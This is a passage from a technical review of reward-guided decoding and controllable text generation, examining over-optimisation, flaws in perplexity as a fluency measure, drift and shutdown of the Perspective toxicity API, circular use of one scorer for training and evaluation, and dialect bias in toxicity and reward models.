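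Adding a safety filter does not remove the risk. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that a filter wrongly accepts some unsafe answers, and choosing the highest-reward answer that passes can favour those answers. Several recent methods try to limit over-optimisation. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a variant of best-of-n that provably prevents over-optimisation when success means winning pairwise comparisons. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine several reward models and calibrate their weights.

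RAD's toxicity results do not show this pattern. Toxicity scores from Perspective, which was not used to train RAD's reward model, fall with each increase in β up to β = 300. Fluency, which the reward does not measure, gets worse.

### How well perplexity measures fluency

If strong control damages fluency, a developer needs a good way to measure fluency, and perplexity has serious flaws. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages from carefully edited Wikipedia articles. They then damaged the passages by repeating the last ten tokens.

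| Text | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original | 412 |
| Last ten tokens repeated once | 35.7 |
| Last ten tokens repeated three times | 14.4 |
| Last ten tokens repeated twelve times | 4.8 |

Repetition makes each copy easy to predict, so obviously broken text has far lower perplexity than the original. A few extreme passages inflate the average of 412, but perplexity fell for every passage after three or more repetitions.

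Good writing can also have high perplexity. The sentence "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity" has a perplexity of 188, while a list of wrestling video games scores 10.4. Perplexity is especially unreliable for short texts. Most passages under 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and removing the final punctuation mark raised the average over the whole collection from 169 to 280. The standard benchmarks use continuations of up to 20 tokens. They give the reference model the prompt as context, which should help, but differences of a few points between two methods may still have little to do with fluency.

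Human ratings agree with perplexity only moderately. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.41 for individual sentences, so perplexity accounts for about 17% of the variation in the ratings. The agreement is similarly weak when comparing whole methods. In the human evaluations described earlier, raters found DExperts as fluent as the base model despite its higher perplexity, and they only slightly preferred CriticControl's fluency to GeDi's, although GeDi's perplexity was three times as high.

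A measure of variety can at least catch repetition. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines the two in one score, where higher is better:

score = (distinct-2)² / log(perplexity)

This formula gives 0.19 for the DPO-trained model described above and 0.23 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, the reverse of their ranking by perplexity. The formula was designed for explanations of AI predictions, and its balance between variety and perplexity is arbitrary. It also cannot detect a change of subject, so someone still has to read a sample of the text.

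### Choosing β on held-out prompts

A good β for one system may be wrong for another, since RAD needed a β four times as high on LLaMA 7B as on GPT-2 Large to reach similar toxicity. A developer therefore has to test several values on prompts like those the system will receive:

1. Set aside two groups of prompts that played no part in training the controller.
2. Generate several continuations of each prompt in the first group at every β, including β = 0, with the same k throughout.
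3. Score them with a judge other than the controller's own reward model, measure perplexity and variety, and read some of the output.
4. Choose the lowest β that meets the target.
5. Check that β on the second group, because the best result on the first may be partly luck.

Suppose a developer wants no more than 1% of prompts to produce any toxic continuations out of 25. With k = 20, RAD reaches 1.4% at β = 50 and 0.5% at β = 100, so the developer would choose β = 100, which gives a perplexity of 13.70. Increasing β to 200 would reduce the rate to 0.2% but raise perplexity to 15.93.

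Measuring rates this low takes many prompts. With 200 prompts, a developer would expect about three failures at β = 50 and one at β = 100, a difference that chance could easily produce. Average maximum toxicity uses the score of every prompt, so a developer can use it to distinguish the settings with fewer prompts.

Including β = 0 matters because steering does not always help. When Wang, Lin and colleagues used Controlled Decoding on Llama 3 8B with one reward model, the average reward fell even at low strengths. With another reward model, the largest gain was 0.06, too small to distinguish from noise.

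There is also a way to tell whether a higher β would still help. For the ideal steered distribution described earlier, the effect of a small increase in β on average quality is

change in quality per unit of β = covariance of quality and reward

where the covariance is taken over texts written at the current β. If the texts with higher rewards are still better on average, stronger control should improve quality. If they are no better, β has reached the hacking threshold. Khalaf and colleagues use this condition to tune a softer version of best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the highest. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs quality ratings for one set of answers, which could come from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every request. RAD only approximates the ideal distribution, so for RAD the test is a guide and not a guarantee.

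A single β is still a compromise between prompts. At β = 20 and k = 20, RAD makes 93% of continuations positive for neutral prompts but only 35% for negative prompts. A setting strong enough for negative prompts therefore reduces fluency on neutral prompts, which hardly need the extra steering. Wang, Lin and colleagues address this by adjusting the rewards separately for each prompt. They sample ten answers from the base model, use their rewards to set a threshold, and increase the contrast between answers above and below it. GPT-4 rated the results at least as good as those of ordinary reward-guided decoding in 67% of comparisons.

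## How far the toxicity and sentiment scores can be trusted

Nearly every toxicity figure in the earlier comparisons comes from Google's Perspective API, and most of the sentiment figures come from one classifier trained on film reviews. Google retrained Perspective while this research was under way and will shut it down on 31 December 2026. Some controllers were also trained with the same scorer that was later used to evaluate them. Perspective often scores harmless text by or about minority groups as highly toxic, and detoxified models tend to handle such text badly.

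### How Perspective's scores drifted

Deng and Raffel rescored the older methods' outputs in mid-2023 and found an average maximum toxicity of 0.384 for plain GPT-2 Large, while Lu and colleagues' paper on policy adapters lists 0.527.

The drift changes relative results too. DExperts cuts the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation by 75% according to the old scores and by 92% according to the new ones. No single factor converts old scores into new ones, because average maximum toxicity is 27% lower under the new scores for plain GPT-2 but 37% lower for GPT-2 fine-tuned on non-toxic text.

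Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023. The number of prompts classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report this as a 49% decrease, though the drop works out to 46%. The most toxic of the dataset's four bands shrank from 25,000 full sentences to 5,228, and the least toxic grew to 48,600.

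Rescoring a model's continuations but keeping the published prompt labels introduces another error. Thousands of prompts labeled "toxic" no longer count as toxic, and these milder prompts lead to less toxic continuations. The model therefore looks safer on toxic prompts than it would if the prompts were also relabeled.

Drift can also reorder a ranking within months. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, was about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its 37 models in April 2023. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank as a result. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd.

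### Old and new scores in one table

Yidou-Weng and colleagues list an average maximum toxicity of 0.385 for GPT-2 Large and 0.520 for PPLM. The table below compares their figures with the original scores, as Lu and colleagues list them in *Quark*, and with Deng and Raffel's rescoring.

| Method | Original score | Rescored in 2023 | Listed by Yidou-Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.384 | 0.385 |
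| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.520 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 0.270 | 0.428 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.242 | 0.363 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.201 | 0.314 |

The table that Yidou-Weng and colleagues use to evaluate LTLA, their proposed controller, mixes old and new Perspective toxicity scores. The score for the GPT-2 baseline is new but those for PPLM and fine-tuning are old, so both methods appear to make GPT-2 more toxic. When one version of Perspective scores everything, PPLM makes almost no difference and fine-tuning reduces toxicity by 30%. Mixing the scores also exaggerates LTLA's advantage over DExperts. LTLA's score of 0.152 is less than half of DExperts' old score but only about a quarter below the new one.

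The policy adapter results may have a milder version of this problem. Lu and colleagues report that their adapter lowers GPT-2's score from 0.527 to 0.138, a 74% reduction. But they took the baselines from earlier work and published in 2023, so the newer version of Perspective may have scored the adapter's output. If it did, the fairer starting point is about 0.384, which makes the reduction 64%.

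Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their generated texts and the date of scoring, and rescore other people's texts before comparing methods. For a continuing benchmark such as HELM, they suggest keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model is added. If those scores change, every earlier model's texts need rescoring.

### What happens when Perspective closes

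According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another service. Rescoring with Perspective will be impossible after that date.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 18 critique it, 83 treat it as a classifier to test or compare against, 61 use it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion, and 29 to filter training data.

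After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to check a published score or give a new controller a score comparable with the old ones. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can test how closely a replacement agrees with these scores, but the archive has none for text that future controllers will write.

Perspective's closure affects controllers differently. TIDE requests new toxicity scores as it runs, so it will need a different scorer. A policy adapter already trained on Perspective's scores will still work, but training another one will require a new reward. RAD, GeDi and DExperts steer with their own small models, so they lose only the scorer usually used to evaluate their output.

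The obvious replacements each leave some problem unsolved. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, has downloadable weights, so a researcher can keep using one version. But it was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions and therefore reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the moderation model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest", so its scores could drift too. With open guard models such as Llama Guard, the prompt's author chooses the definition of harm, so two studies can use the same model and measure different things.

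The sentiment classifier is a DistilBERT model that anyone can download from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so its scores need not change over time.

### When the reward is also the judge

Suppose ten of a model's 100 answers are toxic and a scorer detects eight of them. If training against that scorer removes those eight, the measured toxicity falls to zero, but two of the remaining 92 answers, or 2.2%, are still toxic. Training might also make the kinds of toxic answer that the scorer misses more common without changing the measured result. A second scorer that misses different kinds could reveal this.

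Several of the strongest results may be less trustworthy because the methods were trained using the same classifier that evaluated them. For toxicity, Quark, PPO and the policy adapters all used Perspective as both the training reward and the evaluation metric. For sentiment, PPO and Quark were trained against the DistilBERT classifier that later computed their positive rates. LTLA's link to Perspective is weaker, because its toxicity classifier was trained on RealToxicityPrompts, whose labels come from Perspective.

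Hartmann and colleagues describe a broader circularity, in which Perspective labels datasets, filters training text and then scores the resulting models. They include DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's labels, which seems to be a mistake, since Liu and colleagues trained it on human-labelled comments. But Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, released those comments, so DExperts and Perspective may still share some errors.

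A method's measured advantage can shrink when a different classifier scores the texts. TIDE's advantage over RAD on GPT-2 Large nearly disappeared when Detoxify replaced Perspective. Neither comparison is neutral, because TIDE was steered by Perspective's scores, while RAD's reward model was trained on comments from one of the Jigsaw competitions that also supplied Detoxify's training data.

### What human raters found

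In *Quark*, Lu and colleagues asked people to compare Quark's continuations with those of other methods. Quark's average maximum toxicity was 0.196.

| Method compared with Quark | Its average maximum toxicity | Quark less toxic | Other method less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 21% | 7% |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 20% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 12% | 12% |
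| GeDi | 0.363 | 15% | 6% |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 14% | 10% |
| PPO | 0.218 | 12% | 12% |

Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every other method, but in the ratings, fine-tuning and PPO tied with it. The tie with fine-tuning is surprising because Perspective detected at least one toxic continuation for 36% of prompts with fine-tuning and 3.5% with Quark.

Both results could be correct. The automatic metrics are based on the worst of 25 continuations, whereas the raters compared pairs. With non-toxic prompts, most pairs probably contained no toxic text. A large improvement in average maximum toxicity can therefore be hard to notice in ordinary use.

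People noticed changes in sentiment much more readily. When Quark steered towards positive text, raters found its output more positive than GPT-2's in 58% of comparisons and less positive in 4%. Against DExperts, they found it more positive in 32% and less positive in 18%. Quark was trained on the same classifier that scored it, but raters also clearly saw the improvement.

Welbl and colleagues collected human toxicity ratings for 300 continuations per method, with at least three raters for each continuation. Methods with lower average Perspective scores generally also had lower human ratings, so Perspective was useful for comparing methods. It was much less reliable for individual texts from strongly detoxified models, where most of the texts it rated as very likely to be toxic were false alarms.

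Many of these false alarms contained words for minority groups. One model in the study was trained on web text that had been strictly filtered with Perspective, and 30.2% of its continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

False alarms also become more common as toxic text becomes rarer. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose a score of 0.9 really means a 90% chance of toxicity in such a dataset, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 5% of a model's texts are toxic, the odds become

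9 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.47

which is a probability of 32%. If 1% are toxic, the probability is 8%. The same high score therefore means less after a controller has removed most of the toxicity.

The standard limit of 20 tokens also causes errors. It can cut a word such as "assistant" after its first three letters, which Perspective may then score as an insult. Welbl and colleagues recommend generating longer continuations and removing the unfinished last sentence. Perspective agreed more closely with their raters on longer texts.

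### Text by and about minority groups

A controller trained on biased labels can damage harmless text. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested PPLM, GeDi, fine-tuning and best-of-ten filtering on GPT-2 Medium. They measured how well the steered models predicted non-toxic tweets. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English, the comparison group, and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

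They also compared tweets in African-American English with versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high for the African-American English versions. As they increased GeDi's control strength, the ratio rose to almost 400.

Crowdworkers then compared continuations of 100 prompts, half in each variety. All the methods reduced toxicity, but their text was less fluent and less relevant when the prompt was in African-American English. GeDi continued one such prompt with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

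Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments. Annotators who don't know African-American English may mistake it for abuse. Much abuse also targets minorities, so words for these groups often appear in comments labelled toxic. A controller can then learn to avoid the dialect and the identity words as well as the abuse. RAD's reward model was trained on the same collection of comments, so it may have the same bias, although Xu and colleagues did not test it. They also warn that controlling sentiment can affect which racial groups a model writes about, because sentiment datasets have similar biases.

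Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on filtered web text. Before filtering, their model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well. Filtering made its predictions worse for both, but more so for women. Among the ethnic groups they compared, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans.

This kind of test can miss the harm that best-of-n sampling or rejection sampling causes. Welbl and colleagues show that if a filter accepts any text with a probability of at least ε, the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rises by at most

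−(1/n) log ε

for a text of n tokens. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of all 100-token texts about women. The loss on those texts rises by no more than 0.046 per token, although the model almost never produces them. To detect such a filter, a developer has to count what it rejects.

Perspective can also exaggerate how toxic a model is towards speakers of a dialect. Welbl and colleagues prompted their unfiltered model with tweets. By Perspective's scores, 72% of the tweets in African-American English led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 59% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters scored the continuations for the two groups as about equally toxic, with averages of 0.11 and 0.10.

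### Later evidence and proposed remedies

Newer reward models have related problems. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a rule-based program to translate 1,843 test items into African American Language, their preferred name for the dialect. Each item had a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. All 17 reward models chose the better answer less often after translation, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt was a request for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English, but in the translated version it scored the answer that revealed the PIN higher.

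It is less clear whether reward models give lower scores to the dialect itself. All 17 scored the mainstream answers higher than the machine translations. But when Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, only six of the 17 scored mainstream English higher, and nine scored African American Language significantly higher. Some of the gap in the machine-translated pairs may therefore be due to unnatural translations.

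In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) also found that reward models had unstable preferences. They scored isolated dialect-only words higher than words found only in standard American English, but often penalised the dialect in full reasoning texts, depending on the task and the model. A controller that scores separate words could therefore have a different bias from one that scores whole texts, so developers need to test both.

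The base model can add its own bias. Yang found that recent models, including GPT-5.5, reasoned less well when the same problem was written in African-American English. In a separate test of nine smaller models, splitting the text into single characters widened the accuracy gap between dialects for five and narrowed it for four, so changing the tokeniser is unlikely to fix this bias.

Xu and colleagues propose better annotation and training methods to compensate for biased data, but they acknowledge that such methods were far from perfect. Hartmann and colleagues would also give the classifier information about who is speaking, who is the target and what was said before. This could help it distinguish a slur used as an attack from the same word used within the group it refers to, but it would also mean collecting more personal data about people who are already at risk of abuse.

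They also want a score to reflect how much annotators disagree, and they want affected communities to help define toxicity. They have not built or tested such a classifier. For now, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them.

### The age of the tested models

Most of the toxicity and sentiment results are for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Yidou-Weng and colleagues still used it for their main detoxification test in 2026. The newest base models in the comparisons above are small open ones, such as Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, not leading commercial models.

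Newer models differ in how toxic they are before steering, and a controller has less to remove from a model that rarely writes toxic text. On the difficult prompts used to test TIDE, unsteered Qwen3 4B produced a toxic continuation for less than half as many prompts as Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-2 Large.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tested much longer texts, again with GPT-2 Large. In 1,000-token continuations, LTLA reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.369 to 0.156 and barely changed perplexity. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input. Unless Yidou-Weng and colleagues split the texts before scoring them, the toxicity scores cover only about the first tenth of each text.
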